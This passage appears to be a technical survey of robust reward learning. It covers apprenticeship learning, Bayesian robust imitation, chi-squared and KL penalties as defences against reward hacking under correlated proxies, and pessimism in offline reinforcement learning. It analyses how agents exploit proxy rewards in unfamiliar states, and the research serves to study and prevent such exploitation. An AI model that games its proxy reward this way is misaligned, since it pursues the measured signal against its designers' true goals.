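Syed and Schapire treat this as a zero-sum game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game is the same if the opponent has to move first. The apprentice can then answer with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's, so its margin over the expert is at least zero. Some mixed policy therefore does at least as well as the expert under every allowed weight vector, including the true one. Planning for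 the worst case without subtracting the expert's value doesn't guarantee this.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's. It then shifts weight away from the features on which the policy is ahead and towards those on which it is behind. After the last round, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it found. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture satisfies

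$$V(\psi) \;\ge\; V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon$$

with high probability. The required number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

The margin can be larger than zero because the apprentice is told which features are good. A policy with higher totals than the expert's on every feature is better whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm instead matches the expert's totals, even where the expert did poorly.

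Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a simulator of a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. It had 1.1 collisions per second, as did the matching algorithm, while the worst-case algorithm drove just as fast and had 0.5. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. It and the matching algorithm both had 2.23 collisions per second, while the worst-case algorithm drove at medium speed and had none. So a bad reference doesn't have to ruin the result if the learner knows whether more of each feature is better or worse.

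When it is unknown whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negation. This forces $v^*$ to zero, and the apprentice mimics the expert. Any difference from the expert's feature values then gives a lower reward than the expert's under some allowed weight vector, so worst-case planning penalizes distance from the expert.

They also ran a version with no expert, which sets $\mu_E$ to zero. The car drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, which they describe as driving as fast as possible without risking either. But the worst case depends on where the features' zero point is set, as in the two-action example. A step without a collision scores ½, a step on the road scores ½, and the three speeds score ½, ¾ and 1. The worst weights put everything on the lowest feature, so careful driving has a worst case of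 ½ per step at either slow or medium speed. The car therefore gains nothing in the worst case by going faster than slow. If the programmers had subtracted ½ from all the speed scores, the worst case would have been 0 for slow driving and ¼ for medium, so speed would have mattered. With an expert in the formula, the subtraction would have cancelled out.

Later work kept the comparison with the expert. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) bounds the gap between the learned policies and the expert over all possible costs, even though the apprentice doesn't know how its environment responds to its actions.

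### Keeping the posterior

Taking the worst case over every allowed weight vector ignores what the demonstrations say about which weights are likely. Brown and colleagues, whose factory machine came up earlier, use a posterior and soften the worst case. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)].$$

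Here $R$ is a reward drawn from the posterior, and $\psi$ measures how well the policy does under it. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of $\psi$ over the worst candidate rewards, for example the worst 5% when α is 0.95. The number λ sets the balance between the overall average and CVaR.

For $\psi$ they offer two choices. One is the policy's value, $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. The other, which they call baseline regret, is the value minus the expert's,

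$$\psi(\pi, R) = w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \hat\mu_E,$$

with $\hat\mu_E$ estimated from the demonstrations. If λ is 1, both choices give the same policy, because the expert's average value is a constant.

Brown and colleagues compared planning with and without a reference point on a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in one corner. The agent saw one demonstration, which reached the exit through white cells only. The demonstration didn't cover the top right of the grid, where the quickest way out leads through red. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set α to 0.95. With these samples and λ at 0, the agent took a shortcut through a red cell when it used the plain value, but avoided red altogether when the expert's value was subtracted. As λ increased, the agent using the subtracted value also became more willing to take shortcuts.

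The agent without a baseline entered the unfamiliar cells, even though it plans only for the worst case, because white cells might also carry a high penalty. With invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 3 for a white cell and 4 for a red cell under one candidate reward, and ½ and 6 under another. The shortcut crosses one white and one red cell, and the long way crosses four white cells. The shortcut's total penalty is 7 or 6.5 and the long way's is 12 or 2, so the shortcut has the better worst case. If both are instead scored relative to a demonstration that crossed four white cells, the long way scores 0 under both candidates and the shortcut scores +5 or −4.5, so the agent goes the long way. The possibility of a high penalty for white cells no longer counts against the long way, because the demonstrator accepted the same penalty.

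Brown and colleagues judged the policies by their returns across the posterior, without fixing a true reward for this grid, and each version did well by its own measure. The experiment shows that the reference point changes the plan, but not which plan is better, because that depends on whether the demonstrator avoided red for a reason.

Brown and colleagues also ran a linear-programming relative of Syed and Schapire's method, which takes the worst case over all weights. The agent avoided red, but the method prioritized matching the demonstration's totals so heavily that the agent moved quite randomly and didn't always reach the exit quickly. Brown and colleagues allowed weights of either sign because their agent doesn't know which features are good. Syed and Schapire expect mimicry under this condition. The softer method also solves a linear program, but it avoids the step-by-step rule by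 working with whole policies. This took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 cells.

A cautious learner can sometimes manage without a baseline. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the earlier method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. The paper derives the version that subtracts the expert's value, but its experiments use the plain value. In one experiment, a simulated two-joint arm learned to reach a target from comparisons between demonstrations. None of the demonstrations entered a certain region of the table, so the weight on that region could be anything from −1 to +1.

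In testing, the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. An arm that planned for the average reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region and 94.5 at the target, while the cautious arm spent 1.7 and 102. The difference at the target may be noise, since the runs varied a lot and there were only three training seeds, but the cautious arm clearly didn't freeze.

A likely reason is that the weight on the target was strongly positive under every candidate. Javed and colleagues had removed the doubt about the goal, leaving only doubt about the region. In the lava example, raising the target's value under B from 7 to 9 would have the same effect. The detour would then be worth at least 1 under both candidates, so the robot would set off even if staying put were its zero point.

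## Why does guarding against wrong rewards become a penalty on distance?

Syed and Schapire's apprentice copies the expert when it has no information about which features are good. A robot with a proxy reward has some. If we assume that the true weights are close to the proxy weights, a departure from the training-time baseline can still be worthwhile, but the gain has to outweigh a penalty that grows with the size of the departure.

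### Weights within a fixed distance of the proxy

Suppose the true weights $w$ lie within a distance ε of the proxy weights $\tilde w$. A plan with feature totals $\phi$ gains $w \cdot (\phi - \tilde\phi)$ over the training totals $\tilde\phi$. The worst weights for this plan lie at distance ε from the proxy, in the direction opposite to the change in totals, so

$$\min_{\|w - \tilde w\| \le \varepsilon} w \cdot (\phi - \tilde\phi) \;=\; \tilde w \cdot (\phi - \tilde\phi) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|\phi - \tilde\phi\|.$$

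The first term is the gain according to the proxy, and the second is a penalty on distance from the baseline. The robot no longer has to search through candidate rewards.

Suppose $\tilde w = (3, 1)$ and a plan adds 3 to the first feature total and subtracts 4 from the second. The proxy gain is 9 − 4 = 5 and the change has length 5, so the guaranteed gain is 5 − 5ε, which is positive only if ε is below 1. At ε = 1, the worst weights are (2.4, 1.8), and the gain of 7.2 on the first feature is canceled by the loss of 7.2 on the second.

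The form of the penalty depends on the shape of the set of candidates. If each weight could be off by ε separately, the worst weights would be (3 − ε, 1 + ε) and the guaranteed gain would be 5 − 7ε. If the robot knows some weights better than others, it can use an ellipsoid, and the penalty becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(\phi_i - \tilde\phi_i)^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty about weight $i$. With ε = 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 for dirt and 20 for lava, two extra dirt cells cost 0.2 and one lava cell costs 20. This is roughly how a robot should use the posterior from inverse reward design. It can depart from the baseline cheaply where training established the weight, but not where training left it open.

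If the robot doesn't subtract the training totals, the worst case is $\tilde w \cdot \phi - \varepsilon\|\phi\|$, which penalizes distance from zero features. Suppose ε is 2, the training totals are (0, 4) and the new plan's totals are (3, 0), which is the same change as before. The training outcome scores 4 − 8 = −4 and the new plan scores 9 − 6 = 3, so the robot switches. If the designer had counted the second feature from 4 instead of 0, the totals would be (0, 0) and (3, −4) and the scores would be 0 and −5, so the robot would stay with the training outcome. With the subtraction, the new plan scores −5 in both cases.

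### Rewards that agree where the base policy goes

The argument also works for rewards that aren't weighted sums of a few features. A policy's value, rescaled by 1 − γ, is the sum over all states and actions of its occupancy measure times the reward. So we can treat each entry of the heat map as a feature and the reward there as its weight. But we need to limit how far the true reward may be from the proxy. A fixed limit for every state would be a poor choice, because Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

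They require only that the two rewards are correlated where the base policy goes. Let $u_0$ be the base policy's occupancy measure. Shift and rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under $u_0$, and call the results $T$ for the true reward and $\tilde T$ for the proxy. The proxy is r-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{u_0}\left[\tilde T(s,a)\,T(s,a)\right] = r \quad\text{with } r > 0.$$

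Average speed in the traffic simulator meets this definition if the base policy is a model of ordinary human driving. A reward model trained on human ratings meets it too, if it predicts the ratings well for behaviour like that in its training data. The definition places no condition on states that the base policy never visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the base policy as the threshold for reward hacking. A policy optimized for the proxy is hacking it if it earns less true reward than the base policy. The base policy serves as the reference point because its average reward is zero under every rescaled reward.

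To get a guarantee, they split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder, $\tilde T = rT + N$. Under the base policy, $N$ averages zero, is uncorrelated with $T$ and has variance $1 - r^2$. Now take a new policy with occupancy measure $u_\pi$, and let $G$ and $\tilde G$ be its averages of $T$ and $\tilde T$. These are its true gain and its proxy gain over the base policy, in standard deviations. Averaging both sides of the split gives

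$$\tilde G = rG + \sum_{s,a} u_\pi N.$$

The danger is that the last term is large, which happens if the new policy spends its time where the proxy is too generous. Because $N$ averages zero under $u_0$, we can replace $u_\pi$ with $u_\pi - u_0$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the lengths of the two lists multiplied, then gives

$$\sum_{s,a} \left(\sqrt{u_0}\,N\right)\frac{u_\pi - u_0}{\sqrt{u_0}} \;\le\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{(u_\pi - u_0)^2}{u_0}.$$

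Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on the true gain:

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The agent can't measure $G$, but it can train on the right-hand side, which is the proxy gain minus a penalty on distance from the base policy. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

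The divergence divides each squared change by how often the base policy is in that place. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in mud and the new policy spends 10%, $\chi^2$ is about 0.82. If the shares are 50% and 59%, it is about 0.03. The same nine-point change counts far more in a rare place because errors there barely affect the correlation. With r = 0.8, the remainder has a variance of 0.36, so the error could reach about 6 standard deviations in a place that takes up 1% of the base policy's time, but only about 0.6 in a place that takes up half of it.

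### The exact worst case

This bound is safe but could be tighter. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy, and an imagined adversary then picks the true reward that is worst for that policy among all those with correlation r to the proxy. The paper solves the adversary's problem with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the true reward instead of the proxy gives the same answer.

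Write $T = r\tilde T + M$, where $M$ averages zero under the base policy, is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance $1 - r^2$. The true gain is then $r\tilde G$ plus the new policy's average of $M$. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz as before would give $r\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. This is too pessimistic, because part of the change in the heat map follows the proxy, and $M$ is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the adversary can't exploit that part. Removing it reduces $\chi^2$ by $\tilde G^2$, and the worst case becomes

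$$G_{\min} \;=\; r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}.$$

The adversary does best by lowering the reward where the new policy goes more often than the base policy and raising it where the new policy goes less often, after allowing for the part of the difference that follows the proxy. This is again a penalty on distance, but only on the part that the proxy gain doesn't account for.

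With r = 0.8, $\chi^2$ = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. The exact worst case is 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. The table gives both values for several proxy gains up to 1, the largest possible when $\chi^2$ = 1.

| Proxy gain | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
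| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both formulas break even at a proxy gain of 0.6 because both are zero when $\tilde G = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. They therefore always agree on whether a policy is guaranteed to beat the base policy, but they can rank the guaranteed policies differently. A second policy with $\chi^2$ = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.5 also gets 0.25 from the first formula, so it ties with the first policy. Its exact worst case is 0.40, well above the first policy's 0.28, because its whole departure from the base policy follows the proxy.

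The exact formula can be pictured with angles, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.8 puts the true reward about 37° from the proxy. In the first example, the change of policy is also about 37° from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward and the change of policy lie on opposite sides of the proxy, about 74° apart, and the cosine of 74° is about 0.28. Improvement is guaranteed if the two angles from the proxy add up to less than 90°.

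Laidlaw and colleagues show that a worse proxy doesn't give a better guarantee, even though their bound includes the factor 1/r. The bound can never exceed $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With $\chi^2$ = 1, this maximum is 0.5 for r = 0.8 but only about 0.1 for r = 0.2.

### Every convex penalty has its own set of rewards

The link between worst cases and penalties isn't limited to the chi-squared divergence. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove it for any convex penalty Ω on the occupancy measure. With τ for the strength of the penalty and $J(\pi, R)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, their result is

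$$\max_\pi \left[J(\pi,R) - \tau\,\Omega(u_\pi)\right] \;=\; \min_{R'}\left[\max_\pi J(\pi,R') + \tau\,\Omega^*\!\left(\frac{R-R'}{\tau}\right)\right].$$

On the right, the adversary replaces the given reward $R$ with another reward $R'$ to make the agent's best result as low as possible, but a term based on Ω* penalizes the change. Ω* is the convex conjugate of Ω, which is the highest value that $\sum u\,h - \Omega(u)$ can take for a given change $h$. Husain and colleagues also show that the best policy under the penalty Ω is optimal for the adversary's reward without any penalty. The theorem also covers imitation learning, where the agent has no reward and only minimizes its distance from an expert.

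So any convex penalty protects the agent against some range of wrong rewards, even if it was added for another reason. But that range may not include the errors the proxy actually has, so it helps to work out which wrong rewards a given penalty covers.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, do this for the KL divergence and its relatives. Suppose the agent pays τ times the KL divergence between its action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and the base policy's $\pi_0(a)$ in some state. Let $d(a)$ be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of action $a$, with negative amounts for increases. The adversary may make any changes that satisfy

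$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{d(a)/\tau} \;\le\; 1.$$

A short calculation shows why this set produces the KL penalty. The logarithm is concave, so

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{d(a)}{\tau} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) \;=\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{d(a)/\tau}}{\pi(a)} \;\le\; \log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{d(a)/\tau} \;\le\; 0.$$

The adversary can therefore take away at most τ times the KL divergence. It reaches this maximum by choosing $d(a) = \tau\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$, which lowers the reward of the actions that the agent is more likely to take than the base policy is.

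Suppose the base policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, the agent chooses the first 90% of the time, and τ is 1. The adversary lowers the reward of the first action by log 1.8, or 0.59, and has to raise the reward of the second by 1.61. On average the agent loses 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37, which is the KL divergence. If choosing the first action 90% of the time was best under the penalty, that action must originally have been worth 2.20 more than the second. The adversary's changes remove this difference, so the agent becomes indifferent between the two. Brekelmans and colleagues show that under a KL penalty, the agent generally becomes indifferent between all the actions that the best policy uses.

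Applying the same condition to occupancy measures shows how KL and chi-squared penalties differ. The KL condition lets the adversary lower the reward of a place by at most τ log(1/p), where p is the share of time that the base policy spends there. That is 4.6τ for a share of 1% and 13.8τ for one in a million. A penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ guards against all errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most λ under the base policy. These can reach about 10λ at 1% and 1,000λ at one in a million. A KL penalty suits a proxy whose errors grow slowly as situations become rarer, while a chi-squared penalty also allows for much larger errors in very rare situations. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend chi-squared on similar grounds, because it depends on the ratio of how often the agent and the base policy visit a place, while KL depends only on the logarithm of that ratio.

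The zero point also affects which rewards the adversary can choose. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which makes the agent act more randomly without reference to a base policy. With two actions, entropy equals log 2 minus the KL divergence from a fair coin toss, so the bonus and the KL penalty lead to the same policy. But without $\pi_0$, the condition on the adversary becomes $\sum_a e^{d(a)/\tau} \le 1$, which with two or more actions requires every $d(a)$ to be negative. The adversary can then only raise rewards and cannot even leave the original reward unchanged. Brekelmans and colleagues use this to explain a strange conclusion in earlier work, that stronger entropy regularization might make a policy less robust. Penalizing KL divergence from a base policy avoids this problem.

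### Why closeness in actions isn't enough

A KL penalty on actions gives the adversary a separate limit in every state. If the adversary lowered the reward of every action in a state by the same positive amount $d$, the sum would be $e^{d/\tau}$, which exceeds the limit of 1. The penalty therefore doesn't protect the agent against states where the true reward is lower than the proxy reward for every action, such as the hollow beside the dirt path.

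Laidlaw and colleagues use the four-state process behind that example to prove a more general result. The penalty can be any increasing function of any f-divergence (such as KL or chi-squared) between action probabilities. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, they construct a process in which some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalized proxy but earns less true reward.

In an example with a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy spends 45% of its discounted time in each of two places where the proxy and the true reward agree (+1 in one and −1 in the other). It spends another 5% on the path, where the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and 5% in the hollow, where the true reward is −1 and the proxy is +1. The correlation r between the two rewards is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The new policy turns from the path into the hollow with probability 2% per step instead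 of 1%, which moves about 1.7% of its total discounted time from the path to the hollow. This raises the proxy value by 0.033 and lowers the true value by the same amount.

The KL penalty on actions is about 0.00013 times its strength, so the strength would have to exceed about 250 to prevent the change. If the discount factor is 0.999 and the two probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the strength would have to exceed about 2,600. No fixed strength is enough for every horizon. The occupancy penalty prevents the change, because $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ is about 0.063, almost twice the proxy gain.

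The two kinds of closeness are the same if the agent makes only one choice per run, because its choice can't affect which state it faces. Researchers usually model chatbot training this way, treating a whole reply as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL divergences also match if the model generates its reply word by word, since only one sequence of words leads to any given partial reply.

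### What the bounds leave open

Even with the occupancy penalty, the agent may find nothing better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem where no policy has a bound above zero, even though some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward while visiting only states the base policy already visits.

One of their constructions can be illustrated with r = 0.5 and a robot that makes one choice per run. In two thirds of runs it can choose dirt or grass, and the base policy picks each half the time. In the other third it has to cross mud. The proxy scores are 1 for dirt, 0 for grass and −1 for mud, and the true rewards are 1, −1 and 0. Always choosing dirt raises the average proxy reward from 0 to ⅓ and the average true reward from 0 to ⅔. Yet the bound is −0.60, and the exact worst case is −0.41. Both are negative because the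 true rewards could instead have been 0 for dirt, 1 for grass and −1 for mud. Those rewards also have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, so the robot can't rule them out, and under them always choosing dirt would lower the average to −⅓.

For every r there is also a problem in which the policy with the highest bound is the best one under the true reward, so whether the method helps depends on the problem. If no policy has a positive bound, the robot can keep the base policy, whose bound is zero. The bound therefore protects against reward hacking, as long as the robot knows r and calculates the divergence correctly, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement on the base policy.

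A serious difficulty is that calculating r requires the true reward. Suppose the robot assumes r is 0.8 in the earlier example and expects a gain of at least 0.28. If the correlation is really 0.5, the worst case is 0.4 − 0.87 × 0.6, or −0.12, and the policy may be worse than the base policy. A guess that is too low is safer, because a lower r lowers the worst case for any policy with a positive proxy gain. Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose r. They trained policies with several values of r and picked the value that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. This procedure doesn't measure the actual correlation, which could be lower than the chosen value.

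Neither bound applies to a policy that does something the base policy never does. There $u_0$ is zero, so the divergence is infinite and the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily low. If the base policy never touched lava, this applies to any route over lava, however short the contact. It also applies to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' pot of gold, even if collecting it is the only way to improve. In practice, the agent has to estimate the divergence from samples, so it may not detect that it has gone where the base policy never goes. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method sometimes did go there.

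Known features can extend the guarantee a little. Liu and colleagues derive a version in which the true reward is a weighted sum of features with no negative weights, so evidence about grass on familiar lawns also applies to new ones. But the derivation requires the features to be linearly independent over the places the base policy visits. A lava feature that is always zero there violates this requirement, and the correlation then places no upper limit on its weight.

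## How does offline reinforcement learning keep a policy near its data?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed data set, which suits tasks where experiments would be expensive or risky. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives medical records and logs of human driving as examples of such data. The policy that produced the data, called the data policy, serves as the base policy. Most offline methods assume the recorded rewards are correct. The main problem they address is that the agent may choose an action that appears rarely or never in the data and be wrong about its result.

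### Why rarely tried actions look best

Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. From these the agent learns a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, describe the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps. The agent first moves $Q(s,a)$ for every recorded pair towards the target

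$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

and then changes $\pi$ to favour actions with higher Q-values. The target depends on the value of $\pi(s')$, an action that may not appear in the records. If it doesn't, no recorded reward can correct its value, and the agent relies on whatever its neural network happens to extrapolate.

Even when each action's estimated reward is right on average, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is usually too high. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice between actions whose rewards have random noise with variance 1. After $n$ trials, an action's average reward has variance $1/n$ around its true value. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the records contain 100 trials of each of nine actions but only one trial of the tenth. The tenth will have the highest average about 44% of the time, and in those cases its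 average will be about 0.9 too high.

When a task has many steps, the errors also spread backwards through the targets. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the error in one action's value includes γ times the error in the next action's value. With γ = 0.99, overestimating a state's value by 10 can add about 9 to the value of an action ten steps earlier. An offline agent can't correct the overestimate as an online agent would, by visiting the state and getting less reward than predicted.

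### Penalties for leaving the data policy

Behaviour regularization keeps the agent's choices close to the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues give a general form of the objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\,Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda \log \pi_D(\pi(s)\mid s)\,\right],$$

where $D$ is the data set, $\pi_D$ is the data policy and λ is the strength of the penalty. The second term falls as the chosen action becomes less likely under the data policy.

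TD3+BC is a simple version for continuous actions. It combines the standard algorithm TD3 with behaviour cloning, which means imitating the recorded actions:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[\,\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\,\right].$$

Here λ multiplies the Q-value, so a larger λ means less caution. If the data policy is a bell curve of fixed width around the recorded action, the log-probability reduces to the squared distance, up to constants. Suppose the action is an insulin dose and the Q-function rises by 2 for every extra unit. With λ = 0.5, the agent gives half a unit more than the recorded dose, even if the estimated benefit keeps rising up to a lethal dose.

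Behaviour-regularized actor-critic, or BRAC, penalizes a divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, such as the KL divergence. In one variant, the penalty is also part of the target:

$$r + \gamma\left[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha\, \mathrm{Div}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\, \pi_D(\cdot\mid s')\big)\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

An action's value then includes the penalty for any later departures it leads to, so the agent has an incentive to avoid states where it would be likely to depart from the data policy.

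Batch-constrained Q-learning uses a restriction instead of a penalty. It trains a generative model of the recorded actions, draws several candidates from the model in each state and takes the one with the highest Q-value:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i} Q(s,a_i), \qquad a_1, \dots, a_k \sim \hat\pi_D(\cdot\mid s).$$

The full algorithm also makes small learned adjustments to the candidates. The agent still picks the action with the highest estimated value, but only among actions that resemble recorded ones.

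These methods respond to how often the data policy chose an action and largely ignore how well the records establish its value. Suppose a million records of one state contain a poor action 99% of the time and a good one 1% of the time. Ten thousand trials are plenty to show that the good action is better. But a policy that always chooses it has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the data policy, the same as if there were only a hundred records and one trial of the good action. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) similarly finds that behaviour regularization works in a broad range of settings but is often too conservative because it ignores reward information.

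### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism penalizes an action more when there is less data on it. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.6 over 100 trials and another has 0.9 over 4 trials, and the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trials. The first scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the second scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent takes the first. If the second had the same average over at least 7 trials, the agent would take it instead. The data policy's preferences matter only because they determine how many trials each action has.

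Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, applies this to tasks with many steps. It starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. It estimates the reward plus the value of the next state for every state and action.
2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(s,a)$ and limits the result to the range of possible values.
3. It chooses the action with the highest result in each state and uses that result as the state's value for the step before.

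With high probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action simultaneously. In the single-choice example, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is one standard error if the noise has variance 1. An average exceeds the true value by more than that about 16% of the time, so a guarantee needs a larger multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the best penalized average and $a^*$ the action that is really best. If $m(a)$ is the average and $v(a)$ the true value, then

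$$v(\hat a) \;\ge\; m(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; m(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; v(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best action. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for many steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. This bound doesn't depend on how well the records cover bad actions, even though a single rarely tried bad action can mislead an agent that uses plain averages. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features and the records cover the best policy well, the bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the number of recorded trajectories $K$, so four times as many trajectories roughly halve it.

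Conservative Q-learning builds the caution into the Q-function without estimating an error for each action. Li and colleagues write the update as

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_D}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\right].$$

The first term lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favours, the second raises the values of recorded actions, and the last keeps the Q-function close to its targets. If the Q-function is a simple table, setting the derivative to zero gives

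$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

With α = 0.1, an action that the data policy chose 10% of the time and the learned policy chooses 90% of the time loses 0.8. If there is only one other action, that action gains about 0.09. The average loss under the learned policy is then 0.71, which is α times the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. So this form of pessimism also penalizes distance from the data policy. With a fixed α, the penalty depends on relative frequencies instead of the number of trials.

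Li and colleagues point out that most of these methods deal with unfamiliar actions but do not explicitly address unfamiliar states. Small changes in an agent's actions can lead it into such states, as with the hollow beside the dirt path. They add a second pair of terms to conservative Q-learning, one that lowers values in unfamiliar states and one that raises them in recorded states. To find unfamiliar states, they train several models of the environment and check where the predictions differ.

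Disagreement between models can also serve directly as the penalty. In MOPO, a method that learns a model of the environment, the agent practises inside the model and receives the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $u$ measures how unsure the model is about the outcome. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the largest disagreement between any two models that fit the records well, multiplied by the highest possible total reward. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance of staying on the path and a 10% chance of falling into the hollow, while another gives 60% and 40%. The probabilities differ by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 in total, so with a highest reward of 10 the penalty is 6. The agent is free to leave the recorded routes wherever the models agree.

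### Taking the worst case relative to the data policy

A pessimistic agent can still end up worse than the data policy, because a lower bound may be loose for a good policy and tight for a mediocre one. Suppose the data fit two possible worlds. The data policy is worth 5 in the first and 1 in the second, a small improvement on it is worth 6 in the first and 2 in the second, and a third policy is worth 2.5 in both. The pessimistic agent picks the third policy because it has the best worst case, but in the first world that policy is worth half as much as the data policy. If the agent instead compares policies by their worst-case gain over the data policy, it picks the small improvement. That policy gains 1 in both worlds, while the third loses 2.5 in the first and gains 1.5 in the second.

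Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism and build it into Adversarially Trained Actor Critic, or ATAC. For every policy $\pi$, a critic picks the Q-function $f_\pi$ that makes the policy look worst compared with the recorded actions, without straying too far from the recorded rewards and transitions:

$$f_\pi = \arg\min_{f}\; L(\pi,f) + \beta\, \mathcal{E}(\pi,f), \qquad L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[f(s,\pi(s)) - f(s,a)\right].$$

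The term $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared gap between $f$ and its expected target, and β sets how strongly the records constrain the critic. The agent picks the policy with the highest $L(\pi, f_\pi)$.

This policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the data policy for any β of zero or more. The true Q-function for $\pi$ has no gap from its targets, and under it $L$ equals the real advantage of $\pi$ over the data policy, multiplied by 1 − γ. The critic could have picked that function, so the value of $L$ it settles on can't be higher than that amount. The data policy scores zero whatever the critic picks, so the best policy scores at least zero, and its real advantage can't be negative. The training-time reference point in inverse reward design protects the robot in the same way.

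The proof assumes that the critic's set of functions includes the true Q-function for each policy the agent considers, and that the agent's set of policies includes the data policy. With finite data, the guarantee also has an error term containing β divided by the number of records, so a very large β weakens the guarantee.

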